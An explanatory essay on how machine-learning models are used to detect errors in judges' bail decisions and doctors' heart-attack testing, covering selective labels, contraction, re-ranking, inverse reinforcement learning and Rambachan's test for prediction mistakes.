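In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared boosted trees with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. When each method picked out the riskiest 1% of defendants, only 30.6% of cases were on both lists. Among released defendants picked only by the trees, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those picked only by the regression. The lists were more alike for the riskiest quarter, where they agreed on 73% of cases. These models predicted outcomes, but a model of judges' decisions can also use trees to find combinations of facts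 that judges respond to.

The drawback of using hundreds of trees is that they have no short list of weights to read. But weights can also mislead when two facts are closely related, as the numbers of past arrests and past convictions are. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a model may then give more weight to one fact in this sample and to the other in the next, with hardly any change in its predictions. An analyst who reads the weights might report that judges care about arrests and ignore convictions, even though the data aren't enough to separate the effects of the two.

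### What a mug shot adds

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict from a defendant's mug shot alone whether a judge would detain them. It had an AUC of 0.625, while a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the photo-only model achieved 45% of the combined model's improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). It explained 27% as much of the variance as the combined model (0.03 compared with 0.11).

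This is the source of the claim that a defendant's face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing. Little of the variation was predictable, though. The combined model explained only 11% of the variance in judges' decisions, and the photograph explained about 3%. Some of that 3% overlaps with the court records, since a photograph usually shows the defendant's sex.

Age, gender, race, skin tone and traits that psychologists already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network was also using less obvious features. People did little better than chance at the same task. When shown pairs of real mug shots and paid for correct answers, they picked the defendant whom the judge had detained 51.4% of the time.

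To find out what the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained another model to generate realistic mug shots. They gradually changed an artificial face to raise its predicted chance of detention. In one example, the predicted chance for the same man rose from 13% to 41%. The resulting pairs of faces differed mainly in whatever affected the prediction, whereas two real faces would differ in many other ways too.

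The researchers might have seen only what they expected in the pairs, so they asked 54 other people to interpret them. For each pair, these people guessed which face had the higher predicted chance and then learned the answer. Their accuracy rose from about the level of random guessing to 67% after 30 pairs. When asked how the faces differed, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the man looked. Other people then rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings were related to the network's predictions. When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, the most common new answer was that one face was fuller or wider.

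Both features also predicted whether judges detained a defendant. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for the least well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the best-groomed quarter, and 7 points higher for the quarter with the thinnest faces than for the quarter with the fullest. For comparison, the gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

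Ludwig and Mullainathan present these as hypotheses about judges. An untidy defendant may differ from a tidy one in other ways that the judge noticed. In a separate experiment, members of the public made pretend bail decisions about faces that the researchers had altered at random. They too detained the less well-groomed and thinner-faced versions more often. This suggests that appearance can affect such decisions, though these volunteers had nothing at stake.

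If untidy defendants were more dangerous, judges might be right to respond to their appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by calculating how strongly the network's face score would have to be related to rearrest to justify the judges' response to it. The relationship would have to be 1.14, but among released defendants it was only 0.61. To make up the difference, it would have to be 2.88 among jailed defendants, nearly five times as strong as among those released. They think this is implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

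### Copying moves and inferring aims

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Chess suits this method because websites store huge numbers of games and a strong chess program can measure how bad each move was.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built a chess model called Maia in 2020 to imitate human players. They trained nine versions on games between amateurs, one for each band of playing strength. Maia matched people's actual moves about half the time, more often than much stronger programs did, and each version did best on players near its level. The team also trained a network to predict from a position whether a player was about to make a serious mistake. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) had earlier studied endgames, where computers can calculate the perfect move, and found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than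 the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

If judging is at all like chess, a court may learn more by asking which kinds of cases produce errors than by asking which judges make them. But no one can confirm that a single bail decision was an error, as a chess program can for a predicted blunder. Later versions of the chess model Maia, adjusted to individual players, predicted those players' moves better than earlier versions did and made it possible to identify players from their moves.

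Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries to infer the goals that would make someone's choices sensible. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant because she underestimated his risk, the method might instead infer that she is reluctant to jail people. The standard method tends to mistake errors for preferences because it assumes that people choose more or less rationally given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that one cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. The method is therefore useful to a court looking for errors only after the court has decided by some other means which aims are permitted.

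### Language models trained on human choices

Language models can use text that older decision models could not, such as hearing transcripts and doctors' notes, so some facts that used to count as private information could become part of the record. The most ambitious attempt to model human choices with a language model is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, on written versions of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did.

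Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the experiments, or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well. A person given different instructions would have answered differently, so the model was probably relying on regularities in the choices themselves. That matters a good deal if a court wants to know what judges would do under a new bail law, though it may not matter if new cases resemble the old ones.

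Language models without such training have tended to overestimate how rational people are. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several leading models on people's choices between gambles, and the models predicted that people would pick the option with the higher average payoff more often than people did. A decision model with this fault would be a bad tool for finding bias because it would leave out people's mistakes.

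Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems with a chatbot. The problems tested whether the wording of a choice affects people's decisions and whether people stick with an option because it is the current one. Some participants first had a conversation that required keeping track of several interlocking facts, and this made some of the biases stronger.

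Language models then predicted each person's choice from demographic details and the earlier conversation. Their accuracy varied by problem, but they reproduced the biases and the way mental effort increased them. Pilli and Nallur checked the overall pattern as well as individual predictions because a model could score well by always choosing the biased answer, which would make people look more biased than they are. The GPT-4 models did better than the newer GPT-5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at simulating people.

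These were well-known problems, though, and the language models' training data probably included descriptions of the biases. Training data could also include published court rulings, so a court that wants to use a language model as its decision model should test it on rulings issued after the model's training data ended.

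## Comparing decisions with outcomes when half the outcomes are missing

Even with both models trained, selective labels prevent a full count of the judges' decisions that turned out badly, because the 26.4% of New York defendants whom judges jailed have no outcome to check. The share of missing outcomes can be much larger in other fields. Doctors in one large American emergency department tested for a heart attack in only 2.9% of visits, so the other 97.1% have no test result.

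The missing outcomes are a problem mainly because they are not missing at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the decisions the analyst wants to evaluate also determine which outcomes she sees. Judges choose which defendants to release, so released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

### A tattoo that the records lack

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos, which a judge can see but the records don't mention. Suppose 100 young men have identical records and 40 of them have gang tattoos. If released, 60% of the men with tattoos would miss court, compared with 10% of the others. The judges jail all 40 and release the other 60, six of whom miss court.

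An outcome model trained on the 60 released men estimates a 10% risk of missing court for anyone with this record. It predicts that the 40 jailed men would miss four court dates if released, when the true number is 24. An analyst who trusted the model would wrongly criticise some of the judges' best decisions by reporting that they had jailed 40 low-risk men for no reason.

Suppose instead that the judges jailed those 40 men because they were scruffy, and scruffiness had nothing to do with risk. Then the model's 10% is right for the jailed men too, and the criticism is fair. The database looks the same in both cases, so the analyst can't determine which one is true, even with a larger sample or a better algorithm.

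Missing outcomes are a problem in only one direction, though. The analyst knows that jailing a released defendant would have kept him from skipping his court date. She has to guess only what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues built their main comparison around this difference.

### Jailing more people in order of risk

They first looked at the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of them. More than half of those released missed court, as the calibration check showed, and police rearrested 62.7% of them, so the judges do not seem to have picked out the people who were safer than predicted.

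That still doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to release these defendants. They may have known the risk and thought jail too harsh anyway. If so, everyone they did jail should have been even riskier. No one can check this within a single judge's cases, because the records don't contain her risk estimates. But some judges are stricter than others, so researchers can look at which additional defendants the stricter ones jail.

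The method, called contraction, starts with the cases a lenient decision-maker released and hypothetically detains more of them in order of a model's score. Suppose the rota gives a lenient judge and a strict judge 100 defendants each. The lenient judge jails 10 and the strict judge jails 20. The analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if they had gone to jail. She then compares the number of missed court dates among the remaining 80 with the number among the 80 the strict judge released. The two groups came from the same mix of defendants, and the comparison uses only outcomes that really happened.

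Kleinberg and colleagues divided New York's judges into five groups by leniency. They compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and only where at least five judges had heard cases. The other four groups jailed a larger share of their defendants than the most lenient group did, by 6.6, 9.6, 13.5 and 22.3 percentage points, or 13.0 on average.

That 13.0-point increase in jailing reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. (The study calls this outcome "crime", which in its New York results usually means a missed court date.) Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction with the full 13.0 points.

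The difference comes from whom the stricter judges chose to jail. To match the jailing rate of the second most lenient group of judges, the model would have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only a third of that group's extra detainees came from there. The other two-thirds had lower predicted risk, and the judges jailed them while releasing riskier defendants.

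A high threshold can't explain this. If all the judges ranked defendants as the model does and differed only in how much risk they would accept, a stricter judge would go further down the same list. The judges chose better than at random, but their choices were far from the model's order.

The judges already had the checklist's recommendation, so the model did better than judges and checklist together. But much of the improvement didn't require machine learning. Ordinary logistic regression also outperformed the judges, and boosted trees increased that gain by about 25%.

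### Whether the lenient judges deserve the credit

Contraction gives the model an advantage because the model adds to detentions that the lenient judges have already chosen. If those judges were unusually good at noticing things like tattoos, the combination might do well because of the judges' skill.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people released by the stricter judges. If the lenient judges were especially good at weeding out bad risks, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested. The model would then have predicted too few missed court dates for the stricter judges' defendants, but its predictions were about right.

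The result also suggests that the stricter judges did not use good private information to choose their extra detentions. If they had, the people they still released should have been safer than the model predicted.

Another check used the fact that the same judge releases more people on some shifts than on others. If she released more people because she saw good signs that were missing from the records, those she released on these shifts should have missed court less often than their records suggested. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such pattern.

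The method also depends on judges disagreeing, so it can't be used for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, and no check can remove that limit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling this gap by adding to the training data on the assumption that experts who consistently agree are probably right. That may be sensible in a field where the shared view is sound, but with the knee X-rays it would have copied the profession's mistake into the model.

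Contraction also compares groups of judges, so it can't show how many individual judges misjudge risk. Rambachan and Ludwig later tested the city's judges one at a time.

### Releasing people whom the judges jailed

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation called re-ranking. The model ranks every defendant by risk, and the court releases people in that order, starting with the lowest risk, until it reaches its chosen release rate, regardless of what the judges decided. If the court kept releasing 73.6% of defendants, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%, from 11.3% of all defendants to about 8.5%. If it instead allowed the same number of missed dates, it could jail 41.9% fewer people.

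These figures need a stronger assumption than contraction does, because the simulated court releases some people whom the real judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. This assumption fails in the tattoo example. They used one set of cases to train the ranking and another to fill in the outcomes, so that chance errors in the first wouldn't make the results look better, but this doesn't correct for private information.

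When the release rate stays the same, re-ranking is a series of swaps in which a risky person goes to jail and a safer one goes home. Kleinberg and colleagues split each swap into two steps, first replacing the risky person with someone of average risk, then replacing the average person with the safer one. The first step, jailing the risky people, produced most of the gain, and it does not depend on the assumption because it requires no guess about anyone's behaviour.

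They also worked out what would happen if the assumption were badly wrong. Of 100 defendants with the same predicted risk of 20%, for example, judges as a whole might release 70, while the most lenient judges might release 80. In the main simulation, they assumed that six of the 30 jailed defendants (20%) would have missed court.

The pessimistic version keeps the 20% figure only for the 10 people whom a lenient judge would have released, since the outcomes of lenient judges' cases support it. It assumes that the other 20 would all have missed court, which raises the total from six of the 30 to 22.

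Even then, re-ranking kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing. That means about 14% fewer missed dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 18.5% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. These estimates are safer to quote than the larger ones, which are right only if what the judges saw in the courtroom added little to the records. Both sets assume that every judge would always follow the ranking, which real judges would not do.

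Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation for each of the 25 busiest judges, who together heard 47.2% of the test cases, and the model did better than every one of them. The result therefore doesn't come from one or two bad judges with large caseloads.

The result also held outside New York, in records of 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. The team counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Re-ranking defendants would have reduced failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same failure rate. These gains are smaller than in New York, and they again depend on guesses about how people in jail would have behaved if released.

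### The predicted judge

The outcome model may have done better than the judges because it corrected errors they share or because it was more consistent. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues used their decision model as if it were a judge. This predicted judge ranks defendants by how likely a real judge would be to release them. Like any decision model, it keeps the judges' shared mistakes.

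They ran the contraction exercise again, this time jailing the people a judge would be least likely to release. The table compares ways of achieving the same 9.9% reduction in missed court dates as the second most lenient group.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Extra jailing needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The real judges in the second group | 6.6 |
| The predicted judge | 4.7 |
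| The outcome model | 2.8 |

The predicted judge did better than the judges it imitated, and saved half as much jailing as the outcome model could have saved.

Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, this model keeps the usual pattern of decisions and drops the departures from it. Dropping them improved the results, so the departures must have been mostly noise. If private information had made them helpful on the whole, the results would have gotten worse.

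In lens model terms, the judges' *C* was too small to make up for their inconsistency. Some departures may still have been excellent decisions. Others may have served an aim besides getting people back to court, but this comparison counts those departures as noise.

The other half of the saving came from using the recorded facts differently from how the judges did. That could include correcting a bias the judges shared, such as giving too little weight to missed court dates, or finding combinations of facts that no judge would notice.

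Another possible explanation for the predicted judge's success is that it learned from many judges at once, so one judge's harshness towards theft may have cancelled out another's leniency. Averaging alone made the psychologists' ratings more accurate. If averaging were the full explanation here, the predicted judge could do better than most of the judges even if each of them were perfectly consistent.

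For this reason Kleinberg and colleagues also built models of single judges with large caseloads. A model of one judge doesn't average over several judges' decisions, so if it decides better than the judge does, the improvement has to come from removing her own inconsistency.

### When the missing outcome shows up later

Contraction works for bail because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would jail, which shows what those people do when released. In medicine, researchers can sometimes observe the missing outcomes more directly. A patient whom a doctor sends home with an undiagnosed heart attack may return to the hospital as an emergency, whereas a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court.

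In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this approach to study 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a highly ranked urban hospital between 2010 and 2015. They define a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on X-rays. The cardiologist can usually open a blockage during the same procedure by inserting a small metal tube called a stent. Doctors can instead start with a stress test, which checks how the heart copes with exercise or a stimulating drug.

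Neither test should be ordered for everyone. In an appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) put the cost at about $4,000 for a stress test and nearly $30,000 for catheterisation, which also carries a small risk of stroke.

Even working out who had been tested took some effort. Hospitals record procedures with billing codes that change every year, and the appendix lists 59 codes for catheterisation and 106 for stress tests. In national insurance data, including the codes that earlier studies usually left out increased the number of tests found by 11%. Without those codes, an analyst would have counted some tested patients as untested.

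Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an outcome model on 16,405 facts about each patient, all available when the visit began, to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. They used the model only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might be handling badly, then used the patients' real outcomes to check whether doctors were. This protects the conclusion from flaws in the model. A poor model might miss a group that doctors neglect, but if it finds one and those patients go on to have heart attacks, they were in danger even if the model is flawed.

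### Tests on the wrong patients

Wasted tests are easier to identify than missed ones because tested patients have results. Overall, 14.6% of tested patients went on to treatment, but the rate was 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the tenth with the highest.

Testing looked like good value on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but the cost varied widely with patients' risk. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients cost $1,352,466 per year of life gained, while tests on the highest-risk fifth cost $46,017. If the hospital had been willing to pay no more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit, it would have dropped 62% of its tests.

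That doesn't show that doctors misjudged anyone's risk. A doctor who earns money from each test, or fears a lawsuit, might knowingly test people who don't need it. But those motives wouldn't lead her to skip high-risk patients. If doctors both test low-risk patients unnecessarily and miss high-risk ones, a more likely explanation is that they rank patients' risks incorrectly, as with the New York judges.

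Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients the model placed in the highest risk group. The outcomes of the untested patients are unknown, which is the selective labels problem. In the sample used for checking, tests had found 266 blockages, and the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would find another 2,738. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that number implausible and had a way to investigate why it was wrong.

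Some patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the doctors had seen but the model's data did not include. When the researchers gave the ECGs to a second model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had good reasons for leaving many of them untested.

The doctors could see the ECG, which the model lacked, and they were reading it correctly. Filling in missing outcomes from similar-looking cases would therefore have overstated the number of missed heart attacks many times over. The evidence suggests that the same method caused only limited error in New York, but the emergency department result is a reason to be cautious about the larger bail figures.

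### What happened to the untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to patients over the next 30 days instead of guessing test results. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart attacks that were diagnosed late and confirmed by a blood test. They could see events other than deaths only if the patient came back to the same health system, so the true numbers may be higher.

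Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The risk among all untested patients was 1.1%, so testing all of them would make no sense. But it was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. Together, these two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients.

So these patients were in danger, whatever the doctors saw. They might still have been too frail for treatment, which would have made a test pointless. But the researchers had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as advanced cancer or dementia. The patients the model flagged were 58.5 years old on average, about the same as the patients doctors tested.

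Even when a patient is too frail for a stent, a doctor who suspects a heart attack orders an ECG, because it is cheap and harmless and guides other treatment. So if a patient had no ECG, the doctor probably wasn't worried about their heart. In the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 4.3% of untested patients without an ECG had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients. The gap suggests that doctors did recognise some of the danger, but 4.3% is still more than twice the guideline threshold.

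### Busy and cautious shifts

This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show that a test would have helped. A direct method would be to test some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between the hospital's shifts as a substitute for random testing. The nurses who first see a patient influence what the doctor does later, for instance by mentioning that the patient was sweating, and doctors order more tests on some shifts than on others. Patients who arrive at the same hour on the same day of the week meet one team rather than another largely by chance.

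Patients on different shifts looked similar in age, sex, race and income. Those on high-testing shifts had very slightly higher predicted risk, which would tend to make those shifts look worse.

Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health for patients as a whole, but it did for the riskiest fifth. Their death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least.

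The direction of this result fits the rest of the evidence, but its size is hard to believe. In the study's example, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested if the shift was in the top tenth for testing, and a 16.8% chance if it was in the bottom tenth. Three more tests per 100 patients can't plausibly prevent two or three deaths. Another estimate in the study implies a wider gap, with 32.3% of these patients tested in the top quarter of shifts against an average of 18.1%. Even with that gap, the tests would have to be remarkably effective to prevent so many deaths.

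The teams that test more may also give heart patients better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care should have helped lower-risk patients too, and those patients did no better with these teams. This shows that the teams aren't better at everything, but they may still be especially alert to heart problems.

The number of patients who should have been tested is also uncertain. If only the riskiest fifth benefited, and every shift tested them as often as the quarter of shifts that test most, the hospital would do 15.6% more tests. If every group for whom testing looks cost-effective benefited, it would do almost twice as many tests as it does now. The experiment also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test, just as contraction provides none about defendants whom no judge would release.

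Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. They judged 52.6% of the tests wasteful and estimated that missed tests equalled at least 17.9% of the number doctors did. So the problem isn't limited to one hospital. But insurance claims contain no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times, so the evidence for missed tests is weaker in this data.

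### Too few facts and too much chest pain

To find out what doctors were getting wrong, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models that predicted test results from increasing numbers of facts. The model that best predicted the results for new patients used 224 facts, while the one that best matched the doctors' decisions about whom to test used only 49.

This suggested that doctors were ignoring useful facts, so the researchers examined the other 175 facts in the larger model. After accounting for the risk predicted from the 49 facts, they found that the other 175 helped predict who had a blockage but made no difference to whom the doctors tested. The doctors' decisions mostly reflected how the 49 facts related to real risk. They were using a reasonable short list but missing many small warning signs that add up.

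This seems to account for many of the missed tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer ranked patients by how far the 49-fact model understated their risk compared with the full model. Of the high-risk patients doctors didn't test, 74% were in the top fifth of this ranking.

Earlier psychologists, including Dawes, had concluded nearly the opposite. They thought people lost to formulas because they tried to be too clever, and that a simpler rule would do better. Both findings can be true, because a simple rule is hard to beat when there are ten facts and a few hundred cases, but modern methods can learn from thousands of facts. The hospital study also can't show what doctors did with information outside the records, where they read ECGs well.

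Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms that stand out or fit the popular picture of a heart attack. Patients with chest pain were especially likely to have unnecessary tests. This error is bias rather than noise, so a model can learn to correct it.

The usual remedy for wasteful testing would not correct that error. Health economists have often recommended changing how doctors are paid so that those who test a lot behave more like those who test little. But in this hospital, the shifts that tested less also tested fewer of the high-risk patients. Rewarding doctors simply for ordering fewer tests would save money on patients with harmless chest pain, but it would also lead doctors to miss more of the heart attacks that don't look like heart attacks.

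## Ruling out different aims and hidden information

A judge who keeps departing from the outcome model may be misjudging risk, but she may also have private information or other aims, such as keeping teenagers out of jail. The New York comparison between judges and the model only partly addressed these other explanations, because its main results pooled many judges' decisions. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that a pooled comparison reveals mistakes only if all the judges weigh errors in the same way, do so for every defendant, and have the same private information.

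### Why behaviour doesn't reveal aims

A judge's decisions alone, however many there are, cannot show what she wants and where she goes wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by treating behaviour as the product of a person's goals and a "planner", which turns the goals into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and ignorance. An observer sees only the actions, and for any goals the observer proposes, some planner would produce those actions. This is because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed actions.

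That planner is implausible, but others are less so. Suppose a judge releases mostly low-risk defendants and jails mostly high-risk ones. She may want defendants to return to court and usually be right about who will, or she may want them to miss court and be wrong just as often. Both explanations predict the same decision in every case, so collecting more cases doesn't help us tell them apart.

Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The judge with reversed goals and reversed skill is about as simple as the sensible one, because the program only has to flip two signs. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that the judge is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does, or that she has no goals at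 all. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which people could not have learned from behaviour alone. A court needs such assumptions too, in the form of a list of permitted aims.

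### Learning the biases from data

The proof rules out learning without any assumptions, but a few modest ones might be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that expects people to be roughly rational can't tell that the student underestimated the work. A program that wrongly assumes he cares too much about the short term may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing.

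Shah and colleagues instead had a neural network learn how a person plans. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

The researchers simulated people as agents moving around small grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, and some were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half of the agents also acted partly at random. The network inferred each agent's goals from its behaviour. The researchers then scored the inferred goals by how much of the available reward a good planner would collect by pursuing them.

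Treating every agent as perfectly rational gave an average score of 67%, and allowing for some random error raised it to 80%. Learning how the agents planned brought the score to 90% when the network was given the goals in most of the tasks, and to 86% when it started from the assumption that agents were nearly rational. With neither the goals nor that starting assumption, the score was below 3%.

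However, the network planned imprecisely. When an agent was perfectly rational, an exact calculation scored 98%, while the version of the network that had learned from known goals scored 87%. The same exact calculation scored only 9% on an agent that was rational apart from some random error, so precision helps little when the assumption of perfect rationality is wrong. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, and they did not test the method on real people.

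A court could give judges a known goal by showing them old cases and asking them only to predict which defendants missed court. Different aims could not explain their mistakes in that exercise. But applying the results to real hearings would require assuming that judges think the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues consider this kind of assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

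A bias can make someone's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which reward that person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer the preference from this only if they already know that the person is an optimist.

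### A test that doesn't need to know the judge's aims

Rambachan (2024), the published version of the work on prediction mistakes, avoids the problem with a test that doesn't require knowing what a judge wants. The test checks whether any aims from a permitted set, combined with any hidden information, could explain her decisions if her beliefs about risk were accurate. If no combination could, she is making a systematic prediction mistake. Her beliefs count as accurate if they are right on average for defendants with the same recorded facts, so the test allows for her knowing more about each defendant than is in the records.

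The analyst begins by dividing the recorded facts into two sets. Facts in the first set, such as age, may affect how much the judge minds releasing someone who then misses court, or jailing someone who would have returned. Facts in the second set, such as earlier missed court dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk, and the same is true of her private information.

Let *a* be the cost she attaches to a missed court date and *b* the cost she attaches to a needless detention. If a defendant's risk is *p*, the expected cost of releasing him is *p* × *a*, and the expected cost of jailing him is (1 − *p*) × *b*. Releasing him is better when

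*p* < *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The right-hand side is her threshold, *t*. It is 20% if she thinks a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention, and 50% if she thinks they are equally bad.

The threshold is the same for all defendants who share the facts that may affect her aims. Private information can change *p* for one of them, but not *t*. Everyone she releases therefore has a risk of *t* or less, and everyone she jails has a risk of *t* or more. The same must be true of averages, whatever type of defendant the analyst looks at. So within each group that shares a threshold,

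highest failure rate among any type she released ≤ lowest failure rate among any type she jailed

The analyst can check this without knowing *t*. For each type of jailed defendant, the analyst uses the highest rate that the evidence allows, which gives the judge the benefit of the doubt. Rambachan proves that, for aims of this form, the condition holds if and only if some permitted aims and some private information would explain all her decisions.

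### A worked example

Suppose that a defendant's age is the only trait that may affect a judge's aims. Among her defendants over 25, she released some who had missed several court dates before, and 45% of them failed to appear. She jailed others who had never missed one, and at most 30% of them would have failed to appear if released.

No threshold fits these numbers, because it would have to be at least 45% and at most 30%. We can see what the judge is losing by supposing that she jails 100 of the type A defendants she released and releases 100 of the type B defendants she jailed, choosing both groups at random.

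| | Missed court dates | People jailed who would have returned |
|---|---|---|
| Her decisions | 45 | At least 70 |
| After the swap | At most 30 | 55 |

Both kinds of error fall by at least 15, and the number of people in jail stays the same. So the swap is an improvement however she weighs one kind against the other, as long as she wants fewer of at least one and doesn't want more of the other.

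Private information can't justify her decisions either. She had already used whatever she knew when she chose which type A defendants to release, and 45% of those still missed court. Likewise, at most 30% of the type B defendants she chose to jail would have missed court.

### Where the upper limit comes from

In New York, the limit on jailed defendants' failure rates comes from the court rota and, like contraction, depends on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judges see 100 type B defendants and release 96, of whom 11 miss court. Even if all four jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be at most 15 in 100.

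The judge in the example gets the same mix of people. Out of 100 type B defendants, she jails 30 and releases 70, six of whom miss court. If at most 15 of the 100 would miss court if released, then at most nine of the 30 she jails would have missed it, or 30%.

This calculation requires that defendants be assigned to judges at random, but the judges need not have similar aims or be equally good at reading people. The limit it gives is useful only if the lenient judges jail few defendants of that type. If they had jailed 20 of the 100, the limit would have been much too high.

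More recent work still needs such limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy that an algorithm could achieve. When the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the records, the paper's method gives only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. That assumption fails in the gang tattoo example.

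### Why the test needs both assumptions

If every recorded fact could affect a judge's aims, she could use different risk thresholds for types A and B. She might tolerate a 50% risk from type A and only 25% from type B, and her decisions would still make sense. The analyst could then compare released and jailed defendants only within the same type. The judge would pass as long as the jailed defendants of each type could have been at least as risky as the released ones, and the evidence usually can't rule that out.

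As well as restricting the judge's aims, we have to limit what the missing outcomes could be. Otherwise, all 30 of the jailed type B defendants could have been going to miss court, and the judge could somehow have known it. If every jailed defendant might have been certain to fail, no failure rate among released defendants would be too high, and any set of decisions would pass.

So when a judge fails the test, either her beliefs about risk are inaccurate or the analyst was wrong about which facts affect her aims. Rambachan suggests that the analyst choose those facts based on earlier research, or on the law or social norms about what ought to matter, or try several choices and report how the results change.

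When the law is the standard for a judge's decisions, she may estimate risk well and yet fail because she has an aim the law does not allow. The court might still want to change her decisions, but better risk estimates would not help.

Facts missing from the records also cause a problem if they affect both a judge's aims and her estimates. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. A single parent may be more likely to miss court because nobody else can look after the children, and the judge may be especially reluctant to jail a single parent. If she releases many such people, she could fail the test even though her estimates are accurate.

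### The busiest judges in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the New York bail records. They kept only cases with white or Black defendants. They dropped judges with fewer than 100 cases, and any set of shifts with fewer than 100 cases or only one judge. That left 569,256 cases and 265 judges. They tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in total.

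Even so, there were too few cases to compare every type of defendant. Reducing each recorded fact to a yes or no still left 134,062 types, with about four cases of each. The researchers instead sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released. They then compared the released defendants in the five riskier bands with the jailed defendants in the five safer ones. Merging types can hide a judge's mistakes, but it doesn't make an accurate judge look mistaken.

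They repeated the test with different assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's aims.

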